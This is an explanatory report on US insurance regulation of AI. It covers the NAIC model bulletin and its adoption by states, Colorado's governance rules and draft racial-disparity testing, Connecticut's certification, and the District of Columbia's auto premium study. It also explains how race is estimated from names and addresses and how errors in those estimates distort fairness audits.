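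The larger error may be a sign of model drift, which is a decline in a model's performance as new data diverge from the data used to train it. For example, the insurer may have started advertising to riskier drivers, or traffic may have changed. Under the bulletin, the program should address drift and include retesting "as necessary". The insurer decides how often to retest and whether an error of 15% is large enough to require a new model.

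Other parts of the bulletin are equally brief. It says the program should address governance, risk controls and internal audit, but only internal audit has no section of its own. The item on keeping records says only "data and record retention" and sets no number of years. The program should also include procedures for notifying affected consumers that AI systems are in use and giving them "appropriate levels of information".

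The list of documents that an examiner may request is more detailed. It includes:

- the written program and evidence that the company adopted it
- a list of any AI systems that the program leaves out
- inventories and descriptions of models
- records of the data, thresholds and controls behind any particular model
- results of validation, testing and audits, including checks for drift

The department can ask these questions whether or not the insurer has a program. An insurer without one would have to assemble the same records during an investigation, which gives insurers a practical reason to follow the bulletin even though it does not bind them. Insurers may also show that they comply with the law through "alternative means", including practices that differ from the bulletin's.

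### The dispute over "bias"

Regulators argued about the word "bias" right up to the bulletin's adoption in December 2023, InsuranceNewsNet reported. The final text uses the word but does not include it among the ten terms it defines. Under the bulletin, insurers' data practices should include "bias analysis and minimization", and the NAIC encourages tests that identify "errors and bias" in models.

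The omission matters because "bias" has at least two meanings. Statisticians call a model biased if its predictions are systematically too high or too low. In everyday use, a model is biased if it treats a racial or other group worse. A model can be unbiased in the first sense and still biased in the second, as the unaware prices were in the earlier example of two areas.

The NAIC distinguishes bias from unfair discrimination. It encourages insurers to test models for errors and bias, and to test decisions and outcomes for potential unfair discrimination. The most natural reading is that bias is a warning sign in the data or the model, while unfair discrimination is the violation it might lead to. On that reading, an insurer should look for bias but has no duty to remove a difference between groups that state law allows. The insurer can also choose which kind of bias to measure.

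### Which states have issued the bulletin

Most states that issued the bulletin did so quickly. The NAIC's May 1, 2026 list shows that 20 states and the District of Columbia acted in 2024. Only four states followed in 2025 (Delaware, New Jersey, Wisconsin and Hawaii), and none did in the first four months of 2026. Cole and colleagues found that many southern states, including Florida, Georgia and Tennessee, had not issued it by August 2025. None of the seven they named was on the May 2026 list.

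The NAIC lists California, Colorado, New York and Texas separately because they have their own regulations or guidance. That leaves 22 states in neither group. Insurers there must still obey the state's laws on rates and trade practices, but their regulators have not issued this description of the records they expect. The NAIC also cautions that its map does not show whether a state's text contains every element of the model.

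Hilton (2026) reports in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* that regulators had moved on to putting the guidance into practice by April 2026. Two of the states with their own texts have since taken further steps. On June 12, Texas issued a bulletin on AI, *Commissioners Bulletin B 0003 26* (Texas Department of Insurance, 2026). Much of its wording comes from the NAIC, including the standard that decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory. However, the department does not say it is adopting the model bulletin and does not ask for a written AI program, so Texas is best left out of the count.

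Texas goes further than the NAIC on human review. If an insurer uses AI to make a "consequential decision", the department expects a person to review the decision and agree with it before the insurer acts. In the NAIC's text, human involvement is only one consideration in assessing risk. The Texas bulletin does not define "consequential". If the term includes assigning a life insurance applicant to a risk class, the expectation would affect a common practice, since most of the models life insurers reported using for this in 2023 ran without human intervention.

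California may also revise its approach. In November 2026, its insurance department asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

### Colorado's binding version

Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 implements part of SB21-169, the state's 2021 statute on external consumer data. It has applied to individual life insurance since November 2023 and to private passenger auto insurance and health benefit plans since October 15, 2025. It does not cover home insurance.

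The Colorado Division of Insurance's regulation, *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements*, applies when an insurer uses external consumer data. For auto insurers, the definition of this data adds telematics data to the statute's examples, such as credit scores, and covers any risk score derived from these sources. For health insurers, it excludes a person's medical records.

This gives the regulation a quite different scope from the NAIC's bulletin. The bulletin would cover an auto insurer's complex machine-learning model that considers only age, car model and driving record, but Colorado's regulation probably would not, because those are traditional underwriting factors. A simple table that adds 15% to the premium for a low credit score would clearly fall under Colorado's regulation, even if the insurer does not consider it AI.

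Insurers must set up a framework for determining whether their external data and models could result in unfair discrimination "with respect to race". Their governing principles must aim to prevent unfair discrimination as the statute defines it, which includes discrimination based on other traits such as religion, but the framework requires them to detect and remedy it only for race.

Section 5 lists 14 components of the framework, several of which assign responsibility. The board or a board committee must oversee the framework, and senior managers must set the strategy and receive regular reports on performance and risks. A governance group must include representatives of the main departments, such as legal, underwriting, actuarial, data science, marketing and customer service. At health insurers, a medical provider must remain ultimately responsible when external data or models inform a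 decision to deny or modify a request for care.

The insurer also needs written policies for designing, testing, using and monitoring the data and models, and a process for deciding which risks to address first. The policies must ensure that external data are credible, relevant and appropriate for their purpose. The insurer must also document how it monitors its models for drift, selects vendors and reviews the whole framework each year.

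The inventory is probably the most useful component for an examiner. It must list every external data source the insurer uses and every algorithm or model that draws on one, with a detailed description, a stated purpose and the outputs. It must be up to date and include version control, and the insurer must explain any material change. Suppose a customer complains in September about a price she received in March, and the insurer has replaced the model twice in between. With the inventory, the insurer can identify the version used to set her price.

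Insurers must also have a process for handling complaints and questions about external data and models, and it must give people the information they need to take "meaningful action" after an adverse decision. The NAIC's bulletin has no equivalent requirement. An insurer could probably satisfy the bulletin's item on notice by telling a customer that it uses AI, but that would not help her correct a mistaken court record.

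Finally, the insurer must describe the quantitative tests it has run to detect unfair discrimination, including the method, the assumptions, the results and any steps taken to correct it. The Division sets those tests in a separate rule, so this component has little content for any type of insurance until the Division has done so.

### Reports, signatures and corrective plans

Insurers that already used external data when the regulation reached them had to report in two stages.

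| Step | Life insurers | Auto and health insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation takes effect | November 14, 2023 | October 15, 2025 |
| Progress report due | June 1, 2024 | December 1, 2025 |
| First compliance report due, and full framework available on request | December 1, 2024 | July 1, 2026 |
| Later compliance reports | Annually | Annually |

In the progress report, the insurer describes what it has done, what remains unfinished, any difficulties and when it expects to finish. Life insurers had more than six months to submit the report and about a year to finish the framework. Auto and health insurers, who came under the rules later, had less than seven weeks for the report and less than nine months for the framework, although they could learn from the life insurers' experience.

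The compliance report summarizes how the insurer meets the first 13 components of Section 5. It must also give the title and qualifications of each person responsible for compliance and match each person to specific requirements. An officer must sign the report and attest that the insurer complies. If the insurer cannot attest, it must submit a corrective action plan.

An insurer that cannot truthfully sign the statement of compliance can file a corrective plan instead, but the regulation does not guarantee leniency if it does. Noncompliance can still lead to civil penalties, orders to stop a practice, or the suspension or loss of a license. An insurer with a minor gap therefore has some incentive to interpret the requirements generously and sign.

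The report, including its executive summary, may not exceed ten pages, which leaves less than a page for each component. It is therefore more of an index than a description of the models, and the Division has to request the underlying documents to learn how a particular score works.

Insurers that do not use external data must have an officer attest to that every year, and they must file a compliance report before they start using it. Every insurer in the three covered lines therefore has to tell Colorado's Division of Insurance whether it uses external data, which gives the state a regular count of users. The NAIC's bulletin produces no such count, because an insurer can keep its program on file without telling anyone.

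The public has much less access to this information. A confidentiality provision in SB21-169 covers the reports, including the first ones from auto and health insurers. The regulation does not require the Division to publish the findings, even as totals. A Colorado driver can therefore know that her insurer had to file a report by July 1, 2026, but the regulation gives her no way to find out whether the insurer attested to compliance or submitted a corrective plan.

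### Connecticut's annual certification

Connecticut issued the NAIC's bulletin with an added filing requirement. Bulletin MC-25, the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), required domestic insurers, meaning those with their legal home in the state, to complete an AI certification by September 1, 2024, and every year after that. Other insurers that sell in Connecticut should also keep an AI program, but they do not have to certify.

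An insurer that relies on "alternative means" of compliance must describe them in its certification. In other states, an insurer can rely on the same phrase to depart from the bulletin and doesn't have to explain itself until an examiner asks.

Connecticut's insurance department also strengthened some of the NAIC's wording. It wrote that insurers "must" act to minimize the risks of AI, where the NAIC wrote "should". The NAIC encourages insurers to develop and use tests for errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination, while Connecticut says the AI program should specifically address those tests. Connecticut also changed the governance items from ones an insurer "should consider addressing" to ones it "should address".

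In another respect, Connecticut's approach may have become less demanding. MC-25 replaced a 2022 notice on insurers' use of big data, which had its own certification. The law firm Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) raises the possibility of a "softer stance on data". Insurers now certify that they will provide, on request, the documents listed in the bulletin, but according to Day Pitney, that list no longer explicitly includes the data used to build models. The change could make proxies harder to detect. A description of a dataset may show that it contains ZIP codes, but an examiner would need the data itself to measure how closely those ZIP codes track race.

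Connecticut is considering stricter rules that would require ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, as Rodriguez (2026) reported on December 4 in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. Insurers would also need mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions.

Both ideas go beyond the model bulletin, under which insurers retest "as necessary" and identify "constraints and controls on automation". The proposed halting mechanism appears to address newer systems, AI agents that can open files, send messages or change a policy, whereas a conventional pricing model only calculates a number. An agent could do something that nobody at the insurer had authorized, and the insurer would discover it too late in a yearly review.

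### One driving score in two states

An imaginary auto insurer sells policies in Pennsylvania, which has issued the model bulletin, and in Colorado. Its phone app records braking, speed and time of day, and a model turns the records into a score. The score can lower or raise the premium by up to 20%. The 22-year-old driver from the earlier example brakes gently and gets 10% off, so her premium falls from $1,267 to about $1,140. The insurer built the model itself and has used it since 2024.

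In Pennsylvania, the insurer starts by assessing the risk. The score affects what people pay, no employee reviews individual results, and customers may find the score hard to understand, so the insurer chooses fairly strict controls. It adds the model to its AI program, which also covers its chatbot and fraud detection system. It then keeps the documents in case an examiner asks for them.

In Colorado, the insurer first has to determine whether it uses external consumer data. Its telematics data count, even though they come from its own app, because the definition for auto insurers lists telematics. The chatbot and the fraud system fall outside the regulation unless they also use external data. The insurer would have filed its progress report by December 1, 2025 and its first signed compliance report by July 1, 2026.

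| Subject | Documents in Pennsylvania | Documents in Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Overall program | Written AI program for all AI systems in regulated practices | Governing principles and policies for external data and models that use them |
| Responsibility | Description of senior managers' accountability to the board | Records of board oversight, senior managers' duties and the governance group |
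| Risk | The insurer's own assessment of potential harm | Procedure for assessing and prioritizing risks |
| Inventory | List and description of predictive models | List of external data and models, with versions, purposes, outputs and explanations of changes |
| Data | Records of lineage, quality, suitability and bias analysis | Policies to ensure that data are credible, relevant and appropriate |
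| Performance | Validation results and drift checks | Validation procedures and a description of monitoring, including for drift |
| Discrimination tests | Results of any tests the insurer chooses to run | Description and results of the tests the Division requires |
| Customers | Procedure for giving notice that AI is in use | Procedure for complaints and for information after an adverse decision |
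| Review | Monitoring and audit records, with no set schedule | Documented annual review |
| Filing | None unless the department asks | Progress report, then an annual signed report or corrective plan |

The two sets of documents overlap so much that the insurer would probably write one program and add a Colorado supplement. The supplement would cost little compared with building the inventory and validating the model. Colorado mainly adds a deadline and a named company position responsible for each requirement.

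Suppose another customer takes the bus to work, and the app records the bus driver's hard braking as her own, so her score drops and her premium rises. In Pennsylvania, a general notice may have told her that the insurer uses AI, but the bulletin does not specify whether she should learn which trips affected her score. In Colorado, the insurer's complaint procedure must give her the information she needs to act, which would reasonably include those trips.

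Neither set of documents would settle whether the score is fair to different racial groups. A score might penalize the hours when night-shift workers drive, and some racial groups may work more night shifts than others. The Pennsylvania program could describe the data, the controls and the model's accuracy in detail without measuring that effect. In Colorado, the insurer would have to measure it if the Division's required tests covered auto insurance scores of this kind.

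If the insurer were based in Connecticut, it would also certify its compliance there each September. The certification would cover its use of AI in general and might not describe the driving score.

### What the bulletin leaves unspecified

Cole and colleagues consider the model bulletin strong guidance but want it to give insurers more specific direction. They suggest that regulators recommend how often to test models, such as quarterly, twice a year or annually, and set baseline tests for fairness, accuracy and drift. They also want clearer guidance on which measurements insurers should document, such as error rates. For consumers, they propose standard wording to disclose AI use and notify people of adverse decisions, along with a clear description of the process that follows. They intend these additions as recommendations, not requirements.

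The regulators deliberately left out this level of detail. In the bulletin's closing paragraphs, the NAIC writes that the goal is "not to prescribe specific practices or to prescribe specific documentation requirements", but to make insurers aware of how departments expect them to manage AI and which records they may have to produce. This fits the principle that controls should be proportionate to risk, since a single test schedule would apply the same tests to a chatbot and a pricing model. Texas used nearly the same language in its 2026 bulletin.

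The case for flexibility is strongest for numerical benchmarks, because a suitable threshold depends on the insurer's size. Suppose regulators recommended investigating any model when the number of claims differs from its prediction by more than 10%. If claims occur independently, their number typically varies by about the square root of the expected number. For an insurer that expects 900 claims, normal variation is about 30, or 3%, so an excess of 15% almost certainly means that something has changed. For one that expects only 64, it is about 8, or 12.5%, so a sound model would often fail the test by chance. Regulators could design a benchmark that accounts for size, so this difficulty does not explain why the bulletin has none.

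A benchmark for fairness would be harder to write, because regulators would first have to choose between standards that can conflict, such as actuarial fairness and demographic parity. They cannot settle that choice in a bulletin if the state's statutes leave it open. Colorado's legislature at least gave regulators a definition of unfair discrimination.

Flexibility is a much weaker reason for the bulletin to leave out disclosure wording. A sentence telling customers that a model used their driving data to set their price would work equally well for large and small insurers. Suggested wording would also leave insurers free to write something better. Without it, an insurer can put a vague statement about "advanced analytics" in its privacy policy and reasonably claim to have followed the bulletin.

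Cole and colleagues also propose an AI supplement to the NAIC annual statement, the standard financial report that insurers file with regulators. Each insurer would state whether it uses AI and in which parts of its business, whether it has a written AI program, and whether it uses third-party data or systems. They argue that the supplement would not be particularly burdensome to complete and would be useful to regulators, consumers and others.

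The supplement would fill gaps that the NAIC's surveys left. Insurers of all sizes would answer in their annual statements, including insurers in states that have not issued the bulletin. The answers would also show how many insurers have an AI program.

The answers would reveal little about the quality of those programs, since an insurer with a two-page policy and one with a fully staffed department would both answer yes. The answers would also depend on how the form defined AI. If it did not specify whether GLMs count, two auto insurers with nearly identical pricing models could give opposite answers.

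## How models are tested for racial disparities

To test a model for racial disparities, an analyst needs to know each customer's race, the decisions or prices the model produced, how to measure the difference between groups, and how large a difference is acceptable. Insurers seldom know their customers' race, so the analyst usually has to estimate it. Colorado drafted a complete test of this kind for life insurers in September 2023 but had not adopted it by June 2026. The District of Columbia has studied the premiums its auto insurers charged but has never written a testing rule.

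### Estimating race from a name and an address

Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) uses a person's surname, first name and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. It extends an older method, BISG, which uses only surname and address. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, adopted BISG for enforcing fair-lending law. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the BIFSG formula, which in words is:

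P(race | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race)

The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The second is the share of the group with that first name, and the third is the share of the group's whole population that lives in that place, such as a census block. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The analyst divides each group's result by the total for all groups so that the probabilities add up to 1.

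Suppose there are only two racial groups, and 40% of people with a customer's surname are Black and 60% are White. About 0.2% of all Black people and 0.1% of all White people have her first name, while 0.003% of all Black people and 0.001% of all White people live in her census block.

- Black: 0.40 × 0.002 × 0.00003 = 0.000000024
- White: 0.60 × 0.001 × 0.00001 = 0.000000006

The probability that she is Black is 24 ÷ (24 + 6) = 0.80. Based on her surname alone, it was 0.40, but Black people are twice as likely to have her first name and three times as likely to live on her block, which together multiply the odds by six.

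Multiplying the terms is valid only if surname, first name and place are independent of one another among people of the same race, and often they are not. Relatives with the same surname may live near each other, and the category "Asian" includes both people of Vietnamese descent and people of Indian descent, who tend to have different surnames and live in different places. In such cases, the formula counts some of the evidence twice.

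The method also depends on how many names the Census Bureau publishes. Its April 2026 tables give the racial breakdown of 156,620 surnames and, for the first time, 53,616 first names, each held by at least 100 people. For the about 10% of people whose surname is not listed, analysts usually substitute the national racial mix, which provides no information about the individual. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) found that in North Carolina and Florida, 16–18% of Asian voters and 10–12% of Hispanic voters had unlisted surnames, compared with 6–11% of white voters.

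### How often the estimates are wrong

Six southern states record the race that voters report when they register, so researchers can check the estimates. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, compared the most probable race under BIFSG with each voter's own answer in those states. The table shows the share of voters that BIFSG classified correctly.

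| Self-reported group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

The low figures for Asian and Hispanic women are partly due to marriage. When a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, her surname tends to indicate his race rather than hers. Dasanaike studied women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race whose surname matched their new one. BIFSG correctly classified 10.9% of the Hispanic women using their current surname and 50.6% using their earlier one. For Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. An insurer often knows only the current surname.

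These rates come from registered voters in the South and may differ for insurance customers in Colorado. Still, if BIFSG mislabels around two in five Asian customers, a test that finds no disparity for them is weak evidence that there is none.

### What errors do to a measured gap

The simplest effect of mislabeling is to make groups look more alike. Xin and colleagues show that when an analyst uses estimated race in a regression, each group's result becomes a weighted mixture of the true results. Without control variables, the relationship is:

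average for people labeled g = Σ P(true race r | label g) × true average for r, summed over all races r

Suppose Black customers pay an average of $1,200 and White customers $1,000. Of the people labeled Black, 80% are Black and 20% are White, while 5% of those labeled White are Black. The average for the "Black" group is then 0.8 × $1,200 + 0.2 × $1,000 = $1,160, and the average for the "White" group is $1,010. The analyst therefore measures a gap of $150 instead of the true $200.

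An analyst can avoid labels by weighting each customer by the probabilities, so that a person with a 0.80 probability of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black customer. This can make the problem worse. For example, 100 customers might have the same names and live on the same block, each with a 50% probability of being Black. The 50 who are Black pay $1,200 each and the 50 who are White pay $1,000 each because their credit histories differ. Weighting produces an average of $1,100 for both groups, which hides the $200 gap.

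BISG-based methods can greatly underestimate racial disparities. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) compared Democratic registration among Black and White voters in North Carolina. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular BISG-based method estimated it at 24.1. Insurance premiums are probably less closely linked to race than party registration is, so the error may be smaller for premiums. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a similar result for small-business loans, where the estimated gap in approval rates was 1.4 points with BISG weighting and 2.3 with a method based on applicants' photographs.

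Errors in estimated race can also exaggerate a gap. Dasanaike and Imai describe how standard BISG overestimates the white share of wealthy neighborhoods. It is likely to label a Black family there "White", so the people it labels Black are poorer on average than Black people as a whole. If poorer customers pay more because of their credit scores, the estimated racial gap will partly reflect that difference in income. In North Carolina data linking voters' self-reported race to auto premiums by ZIP code, Xin and colleagues found that using estimated race could make disparities look smaller or larger than they were.

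McCartan and colleagues' correction, BIRDiE, raised their estimate from 24.1 to 48.5 points. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Dasanaike found that married surnames violate this assumption. Asian women who share the surname of a partner of another race differ politically from other Asian women. BIRDiE nearly doubled the estimated gap in party support between Asian women and men.

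### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

The Colorado Division of Insurance's draft regulation under SB21-169, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, would apply to life insurers that use external consumer data, or models built on it, in underwriting. Insurers would use Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) to sort applicants into four groups (Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and White), with no category for Native Americans.

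The insurer would then run two tests every year, one on whom it accepts and one on what it charges.

| | Approval test | Premium test |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Approved or denied | Premium per $1,000 of face amount (the sum paid at death) |
| Method | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
| Permitted controls | Policy type, face amount, age, gender, tobacco use | The same five |
| First trigger | Statistically significant difference from White applicants (p < 0.05) | Statistically significant difference from White policyholders (p < 0.05) |
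| Second trigger | Difference of 5 percentage points or more | Premium rate at least 5% above the average for all policies |

A p-value below 0.05 means that if the groups did not really differ, chance would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time. If a difference fails to reach either trigger, the insurer can stop testing.

The second trigger for premiums is less strict than it looks, because it compares a group's premiums with an average that includes that group. Suppose Black policyholders hold 40% of an insurer's policies and pay $10.60 per $1,000 of coverage, while White policyholders hold the rest and pay $10.00. Black policyholders pay 6% more than White policyholders but only 3.5% more than the overall average of $10.24, so the insurer doesn't have to test further.

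An insurer that reaches both triggers would have to find the variables responsible. It would run one regression with all its external and traditional variables, then a second that adds estimated race. If the coefficient of any external variable changed between the two, that variable and any model that uses it would count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft. The FTC applied this check for proxies to credit scores, but the draft sets no minimum size for the change. Adding a variable to a regression nearly always changes the other coefficients at least slightly, so read literally, the rule would classify a credit score as unfairly discriminatory if its coefficient moved from 0.200 to 0.199.

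The test also does not use data on deaths or claims. The draft uses the proxy check instead of the statute's "reasonable correlation" with losses, so an insurer could not defend a variable by showing that it predicts mortality. The regressions include traditional factors, such as medical history and prescription records, but the draft never treats them as discriminatory.

After a failed test, the insurer must "immediately take reasonable steps" to fix the outcome and test whether the fix worked. Under the draft, the insurer chooses the remedy and might drop the variable, limit its effect or retrain the model. The insurer's annual report to the Division would include the differences between groups, the coefficients from both regressions, and the timing of any remedy.

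### What happened to the draft

The first reports were due on April 1, 2024, but that date passed without a final rule. The Division had scheduled a meeting on the draft for October 19, 2023, according to Mayer Brown (2023). The American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade group, wrote an alternative. The American Academy of Actuaries commented on it in *Life Subcommittee Comments to Colorado on Proposed ACLI Regulation*.

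Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to describe quantitative tests in their annual reports. The Colorado Division of Insurance had not yet specified those tests in October 2024, so it issued a bulletin about the requirement that month. An earlier version of the bulletin waived the description only for reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, according to ResourcePro's *The Colorado Division of Insurance Suspends Certain Data Testing Requirements*. The version of June 10, 2026 has no fixed end date and covers life, auto and health insurers until the Division adopts testing rules for each, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The draft testing rule therefore seems to have stalled, though the Division does not appear to have withdrawn it.

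For auto insurance, the Division was still preparing in 2025 to collect data from insurers so it could write a testing rule, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Academy Comments to CO DOI on PPA Data Call* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado gears up to add AI regulations for health insurance* reported that deputy commissioner Jason Lapham said the first regulation for health insurance would focus on governance and risk management.

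### Ratios, differences and sample size

The draft measures disparities in approvals as the difference between groups' approval rates, in percentage points. If an insurer approves 90% of White applicants and 84% of Black applicants, the difference is 6 percentage points. Analysts also use several other measures, which can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
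|---|---|---|
| Difference | Reference group's approval rate minus protected group's | 90 − 84 = 6 points |
| Adverse impact ratio | Protected group's approval rate divided by reference group's | 0.84 ÷ 0.90 = 0.93 |
| Odds ratio | Protected group's odds of approval divided by reference group's | (84 ÷ 16) ÷ (90 ÷ 10) = 0.58 |

The difference in approval rates exceeds Colorado's 5-point limit. The adverse impact ratio easily passes the four-fifths rule, a guideline from US employment law under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests discrimination. At this insurer, the approval rate for Black applicants could fall to 72% before the ratio reached 0.80. The odds ratio looks much worse because it also reflects denials, which are 1.6 times as common for Black applicants.

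When approvals are rare, the ratio limit can become the stricter of the two. Approval rates of 10% and 6% differ by only 4 percentage points, but their ratio is 0.60. Because the two measures can easily disagree, a regulator that lets insurers choose one after seeing the results gives them a good chance of passing.

A common measure for prices is the standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average prices divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely prices vary. If Black customers pay $1,060 on average, White customers pay $1,000, and the standard deviation is $300, the result is 60 ÷ 300 = 0.2, which statisticians conventionally call small. An insurer with widely varying prices can therefore have a low score even if one group pays 6% more on average.

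Sample size also affects the result. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the difference between 90% and 84% is highly significant. With 100 in each, the p-value is about 0.2, and under Colorado's draft the insurer could stop testing, even though the smaller sample is compatible with a true gap anywhere from zero to about 15 points. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* argues that failing to find a significant difference is not evidence of fairness. It proposes requiring the firm to show that the gap is within the limit, and adding a third verdict, "insufficient information", for samples too small to tell.

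### What control variables can hide

A control variable lets the analyst compare customers who are alike in some respect. Suppose a life insurer charges $2.00 per $1,000 of coverage on small policies and $1.50 on large ones. Small policies make up 70% of Black customers' policies and 30% of White customers' policies. Black customers then pay an average of $1.85 per $1,000 and White customers $1.65, a gap of 12%. The gap disappears when the analyst controls for policy size, because customers with the same size policy pay the same rate.

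The control may explain the gap or hide it, depending on why the insurer charges two rates. Issuing a small policy costs nearly as much as issuing a large one, so a higher rate for small policies may be fair. But the arithmetic would be the same if the two rates were for low and high credit scores. Controlling for credit would then remove the effect the analyst wanted to find.

An analyst who controls for every variable in an insurer's pricing formula will find no racial gap, because the formula gives the same price to any two people with the same data. Colorado's draft avoids this problem by keeping external data out of the first stage. But it goes too far by also leaving out applicants' medical information, which is central to life insurance, until the second stage. If diabetes is more common in one group, the first stage may find a gap that has nothing to do with external data.

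The draft also says that insurers "may" account for the five controls, without requiring any of them. An insurer could try all 32 combinations and report the one with the smallest gap. It would have to list the controls it used, but not the ones it had tried and rejected. A rule that fixed the controls in advance would prevent this.

### The District of Columbia's study of auto premiums

The D.C. Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking had reviewed some insurers' models and found that they worked as intended, but it could not determine whether they produced unintentional bias. To examine outcomes instead, it collected data on quotes, premiums and losses from 23 insurers for 2019 to 2021 and hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm that had also helped Colorado implement SB21-169. The department published a draft in May 2024 and announced the final findings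 that November.

ORCAA used BIFSG to assign each policyholder the most probable of seven racial categories. It focused on policies with one car and one driver, which make up 64% of the District's auto policies. The department called premiums racially equitable if the difference between groups was "small enough" after accounting for "allowed factors". It did not set a limit for "small enough" because its aim was to take a first measurement.

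The department allowed a factor if it had a "rational explanation", meaning a plausible reason for its link to losses that an ordinary consumer could understand, or if the department did not expect it to correlate strongly with race. Driving record met the first condition and gender the second. Both conditions require judgment, but the department invited suggestions from insurers and consumer groups and chose the factors before measuring how much of the gap they explained.

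ORCAA started with a regression that predicted premiums from race alone, then added the allowed factors. Adding four factors, including age and driving record, reduced the gap between Black and white drivers from $326 to $295. Adding the remaining factors, including marital status, coverage limits and gaps in earlier coverage, left $271 unexplained, or 38% of the average white driver's premium. Hispanic drivers paid an average of $849, about 20% more than white drivers, while Asian and Pacific Islander drivers paid $722, 2% more.

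The department's evidence suggests that a fuller claims history is unlikely to explain the rest of the premium gap, even though Black drivers had more than twice as many claims as white drivers. Among drivers the department could follow from one policy period to the next, each claim raised the next premium by only about $30, and more than 80% of drivers in every group had no claims. Even if Black drivers averaged 0.2 more claims each, that would account for about $6 of the gap. However, the department had only three years of data and could not follow drivers who changed insurers.

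The quotes differed by sales channel, a pattern that testing a pricing model alone could miss. Agents gave lower quotes than other channels, such as websites, and the racial gap in their quotes was smaller. But Black consumers were less likely to get a quote through an agent. Some people in the industry suggested that agents help customers find discounts, but the department could not check this.

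The method has clear weaknesses. The department did not audit the insurers' data, and it reduced driving records to three categories because companies coded them differently. Race labels are another source of error, though the District bans pricing by territory, which removes one way address-based labels could exaggerate a gap. These weaknesses do not make the $271 difference likely to be a statistical accident, but its causes remain unknown.

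The department also asked insurers what they did to minimize bias. None described taking any steps before using a rating factor, such as checking whether it correlated with race. NAMIC, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, responded that "even with flawed methodology", the study did not support the idea that protected groups face unfair discrimination. If "unfair discrimination" means actuarial unfairness, the loss data support NAMIC's claim, since Black drivers' losses were higher relative to their premiums. But the department was examining whether drivers with similar records and policies pay similar prices.

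### New tests on Illinois insurers

Two 2026 papers apply newer tests to Illinois auto insurance prices that ProPublica and Consumer Reports used in a 2017 investigation. The investigation found that 33 of 34 insurers charged at least 10% more in mostly minority ZIP codes than in mostly white ones with similar risk.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* found that, after accounting for risk and geography, prices in minority ZIP codes were $34 to $158 a year higher, depending on the insurer. All 34 insurers failed the paper's fairness test. *B-Fair* (2026) uses a different statistical approach and estimates the gap at 11–12% of the median liability premium.

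The proxy test in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* works like the second stage of Colorado's draft. The usual statistical formula treats the two regressions as independent and found no significant change at any of the 34 insurers. But both regressions use the same prices, so their estimates rise and fall together. The correct formula accounts for this:

Var(b₁ − b₂) = Var(b₁) + Var(b₂) − 2 × Cov(b₁, b₂)

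Suppose a coefficient has a standard error of 10 both with and without race in the model, the two estimates have a correlation of 0.98, and adding race changes the coefficient by 5. A formula that ignores the correlation gives the change a standard error of about 14, so a change of 5 looks like noise. The corrected formula gives a standard error of 2, which makes the same change statistically significant. Under the corrected formula, the changes were significant at all 34 Illinois insurers, and at 16 they also exceeded the paper's threshold for size. Colorado's draft counts any change, whether or not it is significant. If the Division adds a significance test, the choice of formula could determine whether the rule flags every insurer or none.

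The Illinois results describe neighborhoods, so they cannot show what individual Black or Hispanic drivers paid. The North Carolina study by Xin and colleagues had each person's self-reported race but premiums only by ZIP code. The District's study had individual premiums but estimated race. A convincing test would need individual premiums and self-reported race for the same people.

### Insurers' objections and the replies

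Actuaries object mainly to testing premiums without considering losses. In its comments to Colorado, the American Academy of Actuaries wrote that "unfair discrimination cannot be determined by analyzing premium independent from losses". This is correct if the standard is actuarial fairness, but less persuasive if the standard is a ban on proxies. Still, Colorado's draft test ignores losses entirely, which is hard to reconcile with a statute that refers to them. Requiring insurers to report losses by group alongside premiums would address much of the objection.

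The work of testing is mostly in preparing the data. The Census tables are public, and pricing actuaries run regressions routinely, but matching premiums with losses takes more work. The Academy gives the example of a six-month policy issued on July 1, which can still produce a claim after the data collection period closes. Insurers also record the same discount in different ways. One might use a factor of 0.8 for drivers who qualify and 1 for everyone else, while another uses 1 and 1.25 to the same effect. These problems are worst when a regulator combines many companies' data, and an insurer testing its own model would avoid some of them.

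Errors in estimated race are a stronger argument against automatic penalties than against testing. Lenders raised the issue after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such estimates in its 2013 case against Ally Bank, an auto lender, and critics asked whether guesses about race could justify large financial consequences. Regulators can reply that errors often make the measured racial gap smaller than the real one, so a large measured gap deserves attention. But errors can sometimes enlarge the measured gap, so a sensible rule would let insurers check a failed result against a sample of customers who volunteered their race. Colorado's draft does not include this check before a finding of unfair discrimination.

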